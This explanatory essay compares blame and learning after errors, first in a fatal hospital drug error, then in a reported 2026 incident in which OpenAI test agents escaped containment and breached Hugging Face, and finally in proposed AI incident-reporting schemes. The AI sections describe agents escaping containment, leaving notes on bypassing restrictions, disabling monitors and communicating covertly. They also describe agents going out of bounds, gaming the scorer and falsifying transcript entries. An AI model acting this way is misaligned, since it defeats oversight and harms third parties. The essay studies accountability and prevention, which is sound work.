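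Prosecutors charged Vaught in early 2019, after the inspection made the case public. In March 2022 a jury convicted her of gross neglect of an impaired adult and criminally negligent homicide, a lesser offence than the reckless homicide originally charged. She faced up to eight years in prison. According to WHYY's *Tennessee nurse convicted in lethal drug error sentenced to 3 years probation*, the judge gave her three years' probation, after which the court would expunge the conviction. By then she had also lost her nursing licence. Murphey's son told the court that his mother would not have wanted Vaught to go to prison, but that his father wanted the maximum sentence.

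### What the tests make of Vaught

Choosing the wrong drug was human error, because Vaught meant to fetch a sedative. The override looks like at-risk behaviour. Prosecutors presented it as evidence of recklessness, but nurses and nursing experts told reporters that many hospitals use overrides routinely. Leaving Murphey unobserved is harder to classify, because the sedative Vaught thought she had given can also impair breathing, but the hospital's policy did not tell her how long to stay.

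The answers to Reason's questions also differ from act to act. Many colleagues would have used the override, but fewer would have injected the drug without reading its name, particularly as Versed comes as a liquid and vecuronium as a powder that has to be mixed. Someone can fail the substitution test without being reckless, though, and UF Health's *The Vanderbilt Case* (2022), a bulletin from a Florida hospital system, concludes that she "was NOT reckless". The jury's homicide verdict is consistent with that conclusion.

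The test is also unreliable when several ordinary lapses coincide. Suppose a competent nurse overlooks each of four warnings (the red box, the name on the screen, the powder and the label) one time in 20. If the lapses were independent, she would miss all four about once in 160,000 doses. Almost any colleague could then truthfully say "I would not have done that", yet a million doses would produce about six such cases. Real lapses aren't independent, because someone who is sure she has the right drug stops looking for signs that she doesn't, so missing all four would be more common than this.

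Part of the dispute arises because just culture and criminal law define culpability differently. Under Marx's scheme, discipline is for people who disregard a risk they know about. In Tennessee, criminal negligence covers people who fail to notice a risk they should have noticed, if the failure is a gross departure from ordinary care. A hospital could therefore apply its own policy correctly and promise a nurse protection, and a prosecutor could still charge her.

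### Whether nurses stopped reporting

Hundreds of supporters gathered outside the courthouse for the sentencing, and many nurses said they could have been in Vaught's place. Nursing and medical organisations warned that the conviction would make staff less open about mistakes. Paradiso (2022), in *Rebuilding trust in just culture*, wrote that hospital leaders now had to restore faith in just culture itself.

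Nobody appears to have published counts of incident reports from before and after the verdict, so it isn't known whether reporting fell. The most direct evidence is *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe* (2024), for which Dekeseredy, Haggerty and colleagues interviewed eight nurses at one hospital in mid-2022. All eight thought the publicity might affect how promptly nurses reported errors. Some described discipline, or threats of it, over minor mistakes that nobody would have noticed if they had kept quiet. These accounts help explain why nurses might hide errors, but eight volunteers are too small a sample to show how many do. The case was also getting heavy news coverage at the time, which may have made their fears stronger than they would be a year later.

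The interviews give clearer evidence that nurses became more defensive in their work. Some no longer accept spoken orders from doctors, even if waiting for a written one delays treatment. A travel nurse told WHYY that she would no longer override the cabinet for anything beyond basic saline. Prosecutors might regard that as successful deterrence, and it may be for a drug like vecuronium, but waiting for the pharmacist may do more harm than an override when a patient's blood pressure is collapsing.

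Kentucky's legislature responded with *House Bill 159* (2024), which gives health care providers immunity from criminal liability for harm they cause while providing care. Ladd's *Criminal immunity for KY medical providers who make mistakes* reports that both chambers passed it unanimously. The immunity does not cover gross negligence, or wanton, wilful, malicious or intentional misconduct, much as aviation's reporting schemes exclude deliberate acts. The law might not have protected Vaught, because a prosecutor could argue that conduct meeting Tennessee's test for criminal negligence was also gross negligence. It also does not stop a hospital from firing a nurse who reports an error, which was the first penalty Vaught faced.

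### What hospital staff expect

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) collects surveys in which hospital staff say how their units treat mistakes. In AHRQ's *2021 SOPS Hospital 2.0 Database Report* (2021), an average of 62% disagreed that staff in their unit feel their mistakes are held against them. The other 38% includes people who neither agreed nor disagreed, so fewer than 38% said that staff feel this way. Only 58% disagreed that an incident report feels like writing up the person instead of the problem. The share who disagreed that staff feel mistakes are held against them ranged from 37% at the lowest-scoring hospital to 91% at the highest. Whether people expect to be blamed seems to depend heavily on where they work, as Edmondson found on individual wards.

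These surveys also offer a rough check on the effect of the Vaught verdict. AHRQ combines four questions into a score for how units respond to error, and in 2021 the average was 64% positive. *AHRQ hospital safety culture report shows high teamwork scores*, a summary by the nurse leaders' association AONL, also gives 64% for 2024, based on 284,036 staff at 445 hospitals. These figures show no sign of a general collapse in trust. But the hospitals volunteer their data and do not represent the whole country, according to AHRQ's *SOPS Hospital Database*, and different hospitals may have taken part in the two years. The score also covers all staff, so it could hide a change among nurses.

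Among staff, 83% also said that people report mistakes always or most of the time when the mistake reached a patient and could have caused harm but didn't. For mistakes that someone caught before they reached the patient, 65% said so. This fits the idea that people report less when fewer others have seen the event, although a busy nurse may also think that a corrected mistake isn't worth reporting.

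### Many reports, few repairs

British figures suggest that encouraging reports is easier than acting on them. Patient Safety Learning's *Still not safe to speak up* reports that in the 2022 survey of National Health Service (NHS) staff, 86% said their organisation encouraged them to report errors, near misses and incidents. Only 67% said it acted to stop them happening again, and 58% said it treated the staff involved fairly. *Assessment of nurse's perceived just culture* lists fear as a reason for staying silent, along with doubt that reporting will lead to improvement.

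Capacity accounts for much of the gap. A hypothetical hospital might receive 5,000 reports a year and have three analysts who each work 1,600 hours. Spending 15 minutes reading each report would take 1,250 of their 4,800 hours. If a proper investigation takes 40 hours, they would then have time for 88, fewer than 2% of the reports. If the hospital persuaded staff to report twice as much, reading would take 2,500 hours and leave time for only 57 investigations.

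Analysts have to choose which cases to examine, and they tend to start with those that did the most harm. Vanderbilt's review committee, for example, meets weekly to decide which events with actual or potential harm need a full analysis. Starting with the most harmful cases is sensible, but it can mean that nobody reads past the first line of a near-miss report. One hospital may also see a particular mix-up only once in several years, too rarely for its staff to recognise a pattern that could be visible in a national system.

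Investigators don't control the remedy, even when they investigate well. A safety analyst can recommend scanners that check a drug's bar code against the prescription, but someone else controls the budget, and the radiology department may have to change how it works. The nurse can be retrained without the agreement of either. A hospital under pressure to close its reports will therefore tend to choose remedies aimed at individuals, even if its analysts all accept the system approach.

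### Who draws the line

Dekker objects that just culture concentrates on where to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct, when it matters more who draws it. He argues that culpability is a judgement made by people with particular interests and powers, who may judge the same act differently, rather than a property of the act that an investigator can discover.

The Vaught case largely bears this out. The hospital fired her. In October 2018 the state health department decided against disciplinary action, but the nursing board later revoked her licence. Prosecutors called her reckless, the jury found her negligent on the homicide charge, and the judge described a "terrible, terrible mistake". They were all judging the same conduct, though some knew more about it than others.

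Managers, who usually apply the tests, also think better of them than the staff they judge do. In surveys from several countries that used the same questions as the American ones, 68% of managers gave positive answers about how their hospital responds to error, compared with 53% of physicians and 52% of nurses (OECD, 2024). *Restorative Just Culture* describes how flowcharts for deciding culpability typically lead to warnings and suspensions, and refers to the damage that "being just cultured" can do to staff.

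Dekker's objection is a good reason to distrust a manager who applies the flowchart alone, especially when the manager's own staffing decisions may have contributed to the incident. It is less convincing as a reason to stop distinguishing honest error from culpable conduct. Someone had to decide whether Vaught should keep giving drugs to patients, and refusing to set a standard would have left that decision to whoever had the most power. A hospital can reduce the problem Dekker raises by appointing the judges before an incident, including people who do the same job, and excluding anyone whose decisions are in question.

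### Asking who was hurt

Restorative just culture starts from different questions: who was hurt, what they need, and who has an obligation to meet that need. The people hurt can include the patient, the family and the nurse who made the mistake. *Humanising processes after harm part 2* describes three kinds of need: a remedy for the harm itself, a fair part in the process, and respectful treatment throughout. According to *Humanizing harm*, everyone affected takes part because together they are best placed to explain what happened and suggest how to prevent it from happening again.

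For the Murphey family, such a process might have begun with a meeting in January 2018. Vaught could have told them what she did, and someone with authority over the drug cabinets could have explained why typing "VE" produced a paralysing drug. Instead, the family signed a settlement that kept them from talking about what had happened, and Vaught apologised to them in a criminal court more than four years later. The family might still have wanted more than a meeting, since Murphey's widower wanted a severe sentence and a process built on dialogue has no obvious way to meet that need. Such a process also can't do much if a manager declines to attend.

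The best-known trial of the idea took place at Mersey Care, an NHS trust in north-west England that provides mental health and community services. *The last resort*, a paper on a Welsh health board's attempt to discipline fewer staff, summarises Mersey Care's results as fewer suspensions and dismissals, more reports of adverse events, less staff absence and better retention. In an evaluation published in 2019, Kaur, de Boer and colleagues compared the trust's records from before and after the change, and estimated that the change had saved around 1% of the trust's total costs.

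That is encouraging but weak evidence. The evaluation covered one trust and had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effects of the new approach from those of other changes in the same years, when the trust was also taking over other services. The fall in suspensions mainly shows that managers followed the new policy, which included suspending fewer people. The rise in reports could mean more candour or more incidents. The evaluation did not establish that harm to patients fell. It was co-written by Dekker, a leading advocate of the approach, and two of the trust's executives, who had reason to hope it had worked.

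### The executives the tests leave out

Marx's classes and Reason's questions start from an unsafe act by someone close to the harm. They work much less well when applied to people who decide how many nurses to hire, which safeguards to pay for and how much risk to accept. In AHRQ's 2021 figures, only 53% of hospital staff agreed that their unit had enough people for the workload, and fewer than half (49%) disagreed that management seems interested in patient safety only after something goes wrong.

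A hospital executive who puts off buying bar-code scanners for a year makes a deliberate decision but does not intend the harm that results. The delay probably breaks no procedure, because few procedures specify when to buy scanners. Under the substitution test, the executive is judged by whether another executive with the same budget would have done the same, and most would have. If the whole industry underspends on safety, every executive in it will pass this test.

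The idea of conscious disregard doesn't help much either, because the risk the executive creates is spread across so many patients. Suppose the delay adds one death for every two million doses. No single patient faces a substantial risk, but a hospital group that gives ten million doses that year should expect five extra deaths. Under Marx's scheme, this would probably count as at-risk behaviour, which is handled by coaching, and it is unclear who would coach the chief executive. Making the firm liable for the harm may influence such decisions, but it doesn't identify which of them were unreasonable.

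Vanderbilt's plan to introduce bar-code scanning in radiology was still pending when the inspectors arrived, ten months after Murphey's death. Their report also quotes a published warning that the most common error with paralysing drugs seems to be giving one in place of another medicine. Prosecutors charged only Vaught. Reason's questions could help a reviewer judge whether she should have read the label, but they don't cover which managers had seen that warning or who decided to postpone the scanners.

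## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident and its investigations

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their test environment onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 agents (copies of the models working through tasks by themselves) took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents copied some of the company's private code and data. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were responsible.

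Hugging Face, OpenAI, a team of outside researchers and several news organisations have each given an account of the incident. The accounts largely agree about what the agents did, but they contain much less about the people who were supposed to stop them.

### Six weeks of disclosures

Hugging Face told the public about the break-in on 16 July, three days after it ended. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack run from start to finish by an AI system, though the company did not yet know whose system it was. Hugging Face had already hired outside forensic specialists and informed law enforcement.

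OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a worried customer asking whether its data was safe. According to OpenAI's technical report, a security alarm on 19 July led its staff to look at a hacking test that was still running. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that its own investigation had turned up the address of an OpenAI server. OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July. It also pledged to support a joint investigation, according to *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026).

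*AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported on 24 July that Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, wanted far more detail "so we can learn from it rather than blowing past it". Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, wanted OpenAI to release the details of the attack for the industry to study, and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026) also quotes OpenAI's reply of 25 July, which promised a "thorough review" with outside advisers.

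CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face* recounts a late-July Reuters report in which unnamed sources described signs of trouble before the break-in. They said that agents had left notes explaining how to get around OpenAI's restrictions, and that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. Reuters could not establish whether these events were connected to the attack. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the report contained "several inaccuracies" but would not say what they were.

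Hugging Face published a detailed technical reconstruction on 27 July, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The next day the programmer Simon Willison praised its detail. He noted that OpenAI still hadn't explained how its agents got out, so he pieced together part of the answer from another company's release notes (Willison, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports that on the same day OpenAI disclosed a further intrusion and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the attack had forced the company to pause model training.

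On 5 August, two OpenAI employees told the Black Hat security conference that the trouble went back to May. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*, points out that companies usually publish such details in writing. OpenAI published them in a 37-page report on 26 August. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, released 91 pages of their own the same day.

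The written report came five weeks after the admission, which is not slow. GitLab took ten days to report on its deleted database, but the NTSB usually takes at least a year.

### Who controlled each account

| Account | Who set the scope | Evidence and time | Who could remove material | Management decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's reconstruction | Hugging Face | Its own logs, with more than 17,000 recorded events; about two weeks | Hugging Face | Could not see OpenAI's |
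| OpenAI's report | OpenAI | Its own records and staff; about five weeks | OpenAI | Mentions a few and leaves the review of them for later |
| METR and Redwood Research's inquiry | OpenAI set the dates, and both sides agreed the questions | About 1,300 agent transcripts and conversations with nine researchers; six days on site | OpenAI | Excluded |
| Reuters' report, retold by CTech | Reuters | Unnamed people and Hugging Face's co-founder | Reuters | A few, as sources described them |

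Being frank was easiest for Hugging Face, because it was the victim, and it did admit some weaknesses of its own. It fixed two flaws in how its servers handled uploaded data and changed its alarms so that a serious one would reach somebody within minutes on "any day of the week". The agents had attacked over a weekend, so the response had presumably been slower than the company wanted.

Hugging Face's investigators also had a problem unrelated to blame when commercial AI models refused to help them read the logs. The models' safety filters could not distinguish someone studying an attack from someone planning one, so Hugging Face used a freely available model on its own machines. Its logs could show what the agents did on its servers but not what OpenAI had asked them to do. Dubach cautions that finding no sign of bulk copying in the reviewed records doesn't prove that no data left the servers.

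OpenAI knew the most about the incident and had the most to lose. Its outside lawyers took part in the response, and the experts hired to assist the lawyers included the security firm CrowdStrike. Companies often hire investigators through lawyers because doing so can help keep the findings out of a later lawsuit. OpenAI does not give its reason for this arrangement. It published facts that make it look bad, but it limited the report to "technical lessons" and postponed the question of how its staff had handled the warnings.

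Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also noted that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it had given the agents, which are important for judging whether it encouraged the attack. METR's researchers partly filled this gap. They found that OpenAI had instructed each agent to solve its problem through one specified weakness and warned that other methods would fail the test. So OpenAI had not told the agents to cheat, though it had unintentionally given some of them problems with no legitimate solution.

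### Investigators who depend on an invitation

Three people carried out the outside inquiry. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

On the first visit, OpenAI gave the outside investigators about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out gaps in this evidence in their drafts, and OpenAI invited them back for extra days and supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simpler and broader search. To check whether this was nearly everything, they took 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to find the agent that had sent each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection had produced well over 95% of the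 relevant messages. The investigators' complaints improved the evidence, and OpenAI deserves credit for responding to them.

Many of the transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, too much for anyone to read in six days, so the researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for most of the analysis. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR says that the model made mistakes which went unnoticed for some time, that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and that the researchers could not rule out deliberate deception.

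OpenAI's technical report says the agents were trying to find or steal solutions to the test, which is only partly right. METR found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answers, and went to Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could make their answers look honest. OpenAI's shorter web summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day as the technical report, also discusses the scoring. The agents' motive matters because a company that believed they only wanted answers might respond only by hiding the answers better.

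OpenAI could delete any non-public information except a general description of the terms. The private version of METR's report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30 quotations to protect its intellectual property. It also removed some details of how it had trained the main model. Heidy Khlaaf, who left OpenAI in 2021 and is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, considers this a weak excuse. The institute quotes her argument that nuclear and aircraft companies also care about their intellectual property, but investigators still get access.

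The redactions probably limited the inquiry less than its scope did. METR writes that OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions. But the inquiry did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, response or planned repairs, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether similar incidents had happened before. METR had asked for much deeper access in a proposal published in late July. The Decoder reports that METR wanted investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents, and ideally to retrain models without parts of the data to see what changed.

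In a footnote, METR's researchers admit they worried that a report which hurt OpenAI might make other developers less willing to invite outsiders. They say this "impacted judgment calls" while they were drafting the report and agreeing the redactions, but they stand by their conclusions. Fear of what follows an incident can therefore affect the investigators as well as the company. An NTSB investigator has less reason to worry about losing access, because Boeing can't decline to have a crash investigated.

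Reporters could investigate without an invitation from OpenAI, and OpenAI could not edit what they wrote. Reuters revealed the existence of the agents' notes about a week before OpenAI described them at Black Hat. The weakness of its report is that readers can't judge the sources or their motives. Reuters also understated the time between the first signs of trouble and OpenAI's discovery, which it calculated as at least a week. OpenAI's own dates put it at about eight weeks.

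### The warnings in May and June

Somebody at OpenAI saw part of the problem on at least three occasions.

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others on an improvised message board, and saw agents using the internet when they weren't supposed to.
- On 27 June, a security monitor raised an alarm. Responders traced it to a hacking test in which agents were using the message board, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.
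- On 5 July, after agents had overloaded a shared server, responders found that they had also gained an administrator's control over it. OpenAI took the server offline, fixed the weaknesses it knew of and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. By the next day the agents were back on the internet.

OpenAI's own responders had identified the message board eight days before the 5 July incident. But OpenAI says that the leaders handling the incident, who had to decide whether to restart, did not know about the board or understand its importance.

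The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had reported on 10 August that staff "didn't notice for weeks". That is true of the company as a whole, but some people in it noticed sooner. A company needs better monitors if it fails to notice a problem, but a better rule about when to stop if it notices and carries on.

OpenAI has promised both. It believes its new system for monitoring the agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. An earlier alert might not have been enough, since staff received one on 27 June and let the test continue. The more useful repair may be a new default, under which OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. This is close to the burden of proof that the Columbia board wanted from NASA. But the plan gives few deadlines for its repairs and names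 nobody responsible for them.

OpenAI concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some of these signals could have led it to respond earlier. The appeal to hindsight is partly fair, because on 27 June nobody knew that the incident would reach Hugging Face, and a message board for software agents may have looked more odd than dangerous. Whether the decision was reasonable depends on what the on-call staff knew, including whether anyone had told them about the unauthorised internet access in May. It also depends on whether stopping the test would have meant a delay of a day or a month.

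The report doesn't answer such questions, and one complaint is that it includes almost none of the reasoning of OpenAI's employees. This should bother supporters of blameless review at least as much as people looking for a culprit, because a report that avoids blame by leaving people out can still fail as a blameless post-mortem. OpenAI could have published the kind of account John Allspaw asks engineers for, covering what they saw, expected and assumed, without naming anyone.

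Engineers may have feared getting into trouble for halting an expensive test without good reason, but none of the four accounts examines this. Staff could also have taken the message board for another routine case, much as NASA got used to foam strikes, because OpenAI describes agents cheating in tests as a long-standing problem that it constantly patches. Workload is another possible explanation, since four people told Reuters that OpenAI often runs several tests at once and that they produce data too quickly for employees to watch every system. A promise not to punish anyone would help with fear but do little about routine or workload.

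### Shooting the messenger

Three years before the incident, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch argued in *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023) that people were criticising OpenAI too much. (X-safety means safety from existential risk, such as human extinction.) OpenAI had released its products and spoken openly about the dangers, so it was easier to attack than companies that kept quiet. Critch called this criticism "shooting the messenger" and thought it was discouraging present and future companies from being forthright.

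Critch's argument is about candour, and he still supported consequences for companies. He had signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and in the same post he wanted federal agencies to punish Microsoft for deploying models recklessly. In effect, he wanted critics to attack a company's actions and go easier on its disclosures, which is hard to do when the company is disclosing its own actions.

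One commenter on his post raised this problem. They did not want to credit OpenAI for alerting the world to a danger it had helped create, and called this the reverse of shooting the messenger. The objection is stronger in 2026 than it was in 2023, because Hugging Face was the messenger in July and OpenAI was reporting damage its own agents had done to someone else. Critch also offered little evidence that criticism makes companies secretive. The closest he came was his impression that rudeness from safety advocates had lowered the quality of the debate with one prominent sceptic.

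His mechanism is still plausible, because public anger at any company that admits to an incident raises s, the penalty for reporting in the reporting inequality. Critics can offset this by being even harsher on companies they catch hiding something. Torr, a researcher interviewed by Scientific American (2026) in July, thought some companies might not have been as forthcoming as OpenAI and Hugging Face.

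### A view between security and safety

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) look for a middle ground between two groups of experts. Many security practitioners blame OpenAI for neglecting basic precautions. Many AI safety researchers think the deeper problem is that agents will become harder to align with what people want and better at concealing their reasoning.

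Kapoor and Narayanan agree with the security practitioners that OpenAI did not protect itself adequately and that known methods for controlling agents would have prevented the break-in. But they don't think old security methods will be enough as agents improve, so they also want more research, better tools and standards for how companies govern themselves. They would make AI companies liable for what their agents do. They describe the public reaction as "fierce" without calling for calm, and they credit the safety community with keeping up the pressure.

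The closest they come to the case for dispassionate learning is their continuity hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, dangerous behaviour becomes visible while agents still do fairly little harm and are bad at covering their tracks, so society should get a series of incidents that it can survive and study. They also admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they paid too little attention to risks that arise before a model is released. Few other participants in the dispute have published similar admissions.

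The hypothesis fits what happened in July, but it depends on the records staying trustworthy. METR found that agents had falsified entries in at least 7% of the transcripts. These were small experiments, and the agents falsified entries to fool the automated scorer, not the investigators. If later agents are better at falsifying records, reviewers will know less about the next incident, however openly the company cooperates.

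### Whether the models went "rogue"

Headlines about the incident often said that OpenAI's models had gone rogue. In an interview posted by the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf calls this "a convenient framing" for OpenAI. It credits the models with intentions they don't have, makes them seem impressively powerful and excuses the company. She thinks the real story is that OpenAI sidelined basic engineering practices.

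OpenAI's own experiments support part of her case. When it reran the test with the instructions and software it gives to customers, it found that the models' tendency to attack other systems could drop more than a hundredfold. It had originally left out these protections to measure what the models could do without them. That was reasonable to measure, but it made isolating the test much more important, and the isolation was inadequate.

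The claim that the models had no autonomy is less convincing. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and transcripts show that some of them noted it was outside their task before joining in. This distinguishes the incident from an ordinary security lapse, and any explanation should include it. But it doesn't excuse OpenAI, whose investigators found that training had sometimes rewarded the models involved for going out of bounds. In James Reason's terms, the agents' acts were active failures, and the latent conditions included the training, the weak container and the decision to restart.

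Nguyen and colleagues had warned that an inquiry which starts from the model's behaviour will help the company's defence. METR's inquiry shows how this can happen even when everyone is honest. Its seven questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything, whether they cooperated and whether the test itself contributed. These questions are useful for building safer models, but none covers who at OpenAI received a warning or who approved the restart on 7 July.

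Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in late August as part of an investigation, and that attorneys general in other states had asked the company to preserve documents. U.S. Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of any similar cases. According to Fortune (2026), Ryan said that the company had refused to answer, and promised hearings if Democrats won the House in November. Any such hearings could not begin until the newly elected House meets in January 2027.

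A subpoena can produce records that METR had no power to demand, but it can also make the next report shorter. The staff who let the test continue on 27 June are now potential witnesses, much as the Boeing workers were after prosecutors became involved, so they have a reason to say less.

### More disclosure, or less

OpenAI disclosed a lot while people were angry with it. It admitted responsibility a day after finding the connection, let outside researchers stay three times as long as planned, and published the 27 June decision, one of the most embarrassing facts in the affair. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during testing. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, write that developers quickly identified similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed.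 So the alarm did not cause the general silence one might expect from Critch's argument.

It is less clear that the alarm caused the openness. By 20 July, Hugging Face had evidence pointing to OpenAI and had reported the attack to law enforcement, so the chance that outsiders would find out, q in the inequality, was close to 1. OpenAI would have had a strong reason to confess even if the public had been calm. Outsiders had not seen the events of May and June, but Reuters' unnamed sources had started talking before OpenAI described those events, and a company that expects more details to come out may prefer to tell the story first. OpenAI had also said in July, before most of the criticism could have had any effect, that it would publish a technical report.

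The company seems to have been less forthcoming when outsiders had less information. It wouldn't identify the alleged errors in Reuters' report, and by Ryan's account it refused to tell two members of Congress about similar cases. *OpenAI Finds Evidence It Failed to Monitor Other A.I. Agents* quotes a Reuters report from July in which two unnamed people said the company had found other escapes. In early September, details of several more became public, including one in which agents used an old German wiki to communicate. The European Commission confirmed OpenAI had sent it a report on the wiki case but would not say when.

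Counting disclosures can't show whether companies have become more open, for the same reason that counting drug errors couldn't show which hospital wards were safest. Suppose developers had noticed ten such incidents before July and disclosed two. If the alarm then made them search their logs, and they found 40 and disclosed six, the public would hear about three times as many incidents, but the share disclosed would have fallen from 20% to 15%. Nobody outside the companies knows the real figures.

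There is also no comparison case in which a company had the same incident but met a calmer public. Critch's prediction was partly about other companies and later years. Testing that part would require a case where a developer's agents had broken into somebody's systems without being noticed, and its executives had seen what happened to OpenAI. If those executives decided to say nothing, or told their engineers to stop writing down such incidents, none of these four accounts would show it.

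## Incident reporting rules for AI developers

Until recently, a developer whose agents got into someone else's system could largely choose whom to tell, how soon and in how much detail. Legislators and technology companies have since written or proposed several sets of rules. Some cite aviation as a model, but none of the main ones offers companies the protection that persuaded pilots to report.

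### Seven design choices

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) studied reporting systems in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, dams and rail. They describe a system by seven choices its designers have to make.

| Choice | Options | NASA's aviation system |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning or accountability | Learning |
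| Who reports to whom | Users, victims, employees, companies, governments | Pilots and other aviation staff report to NASA |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety |
| Closeness to harm | From a bare hazard to actual harm | Hazards and near misses, but not accidents |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential, then deleted |
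| What follows | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | Anonymised sharing and alerts |

The goal of a reporting system largely determines its other features. A regulator that wants to hold companies accountable needs names, a legal duty to report and the power to act on what it reads, all of which discourage people from volunteering information. Wei and Heim found that systems aiming for both accountability and learning are rare, and they suggest building a separate system for each. In the nine industries they studied, regulators usually run the compulsory schemes, which mostly cover severe harm, while agencies that can't punish anyone tend to run the voluntary ones.

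The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which covers AI used in high-risk settings, lists both early warning and "clear accountability" among the aims of a single reporting duty.

Compulsory reporting can make companies behave better as well as inform the government. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari of American state laws that make companies report data breaches to the state attorney general. Complaints of identity theft fell by about 10% on average. These complaints came from consumers, so companies can't have caused the fall by reporting less. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report them even when thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about breaches fell by about 13%. A vague or narrow definition of what must be reported can therefore remove much of a reporting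 law's benefit.

A definition that requires serious harm also excludes most of the incidents an organisation could learn from. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. Nobody knows whether AI incidents follow a similar pattern. Wei and Heim chose industries with well-established reporting systems and didn't weigh the costs of those systems against the benefits, so their cases are better for comparing designs than for showing that reporting works.

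### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

On 4 August 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of technology companies, published a draft of a voluntary scheme called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), the drafters came from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members, and wanted "learning rather than blame".

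Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes a proposal under which AI developers, companies that use AI, cloud providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure could report incidents, while governments could only observe. Members would have to report any case in which an AI system got into someone else's system without permission, exposed confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that it had no permission. They would also report some near misses.

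Suppose a member discovers on a Monday that its agent has been inside someone else's database. It would have to tell the owner as soon as possible and, within 72 hours, warn customers whose data it might have exposed. A confidential report to SAFE would be due by Friday, four business days later. The member would publish preliminary findings within 30 days and an update on repairs within 90. It would have to report the incident even if the agent had treated the database as part of a test, because under the draft "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". The rule would plainly have covered the July break-in at Hugging Face. The public report is less certain, since it would be "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", according to Cybersecurity Dive.

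An Nvidia executive, Justin Boitano, told Axios that SAFE is modelled on NASA's aviation system, and compared the software that runs an agent to a flight recorder. The comparisons draw on two separate institutions, since crash investigators read flight recorders and NASA collects people's own accounts. SAFE would ask companies to preserve the agent's instructions, its actions and the credentials it used. Those records are much better evidence than a pilot's recollection, but they could also do much more harm to the company that keeps them.

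SAFE has no safe harbour, which would be a legal promise that a company won't be penalised for what it reports. TinyFish, a commentary site, quotes the draft as saying that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", and points out that a victim's lawyer could demand the preserved records in court. Another Nvidia executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people want to share. But they were commenting on a proposal, and may feel differently when they have their own incident to report.

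Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, once strayed into restricted airspace because another radio call had blocked part of the controller's instruction, and he reported the incident to NASA. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, he supports SAFE but argues that it lacks an equivalent of NASA, a public body with no commercial interest and no power to punish. He also wants each company's report kept confidential and the lessons published by default. If only members see the lessons, he argues, everyone else will keep making mistakes that the members already understand.

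A neutral custodian helps, but it wasn't enough for the American railways. Their regulator copied the aviation scheme and had NASA, the best custodian available, run it. According to Wei and Heim, only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some of those left because they thought the scheme ineffective.

Publishing the lessons also has a drawback, because a company can read them without contributing any. With six developers, for example, each report might be worth 1 million to each of the other five and cost the reporter 2 million in legal risk. If each files one report, each gains 5 million and loses 2 million, so all are better off. But a developer that stays silent while the others report keeps the whole 5 million. Pilots face the same temptation, but their waiver from penalties overcomes it because only those who report get one.

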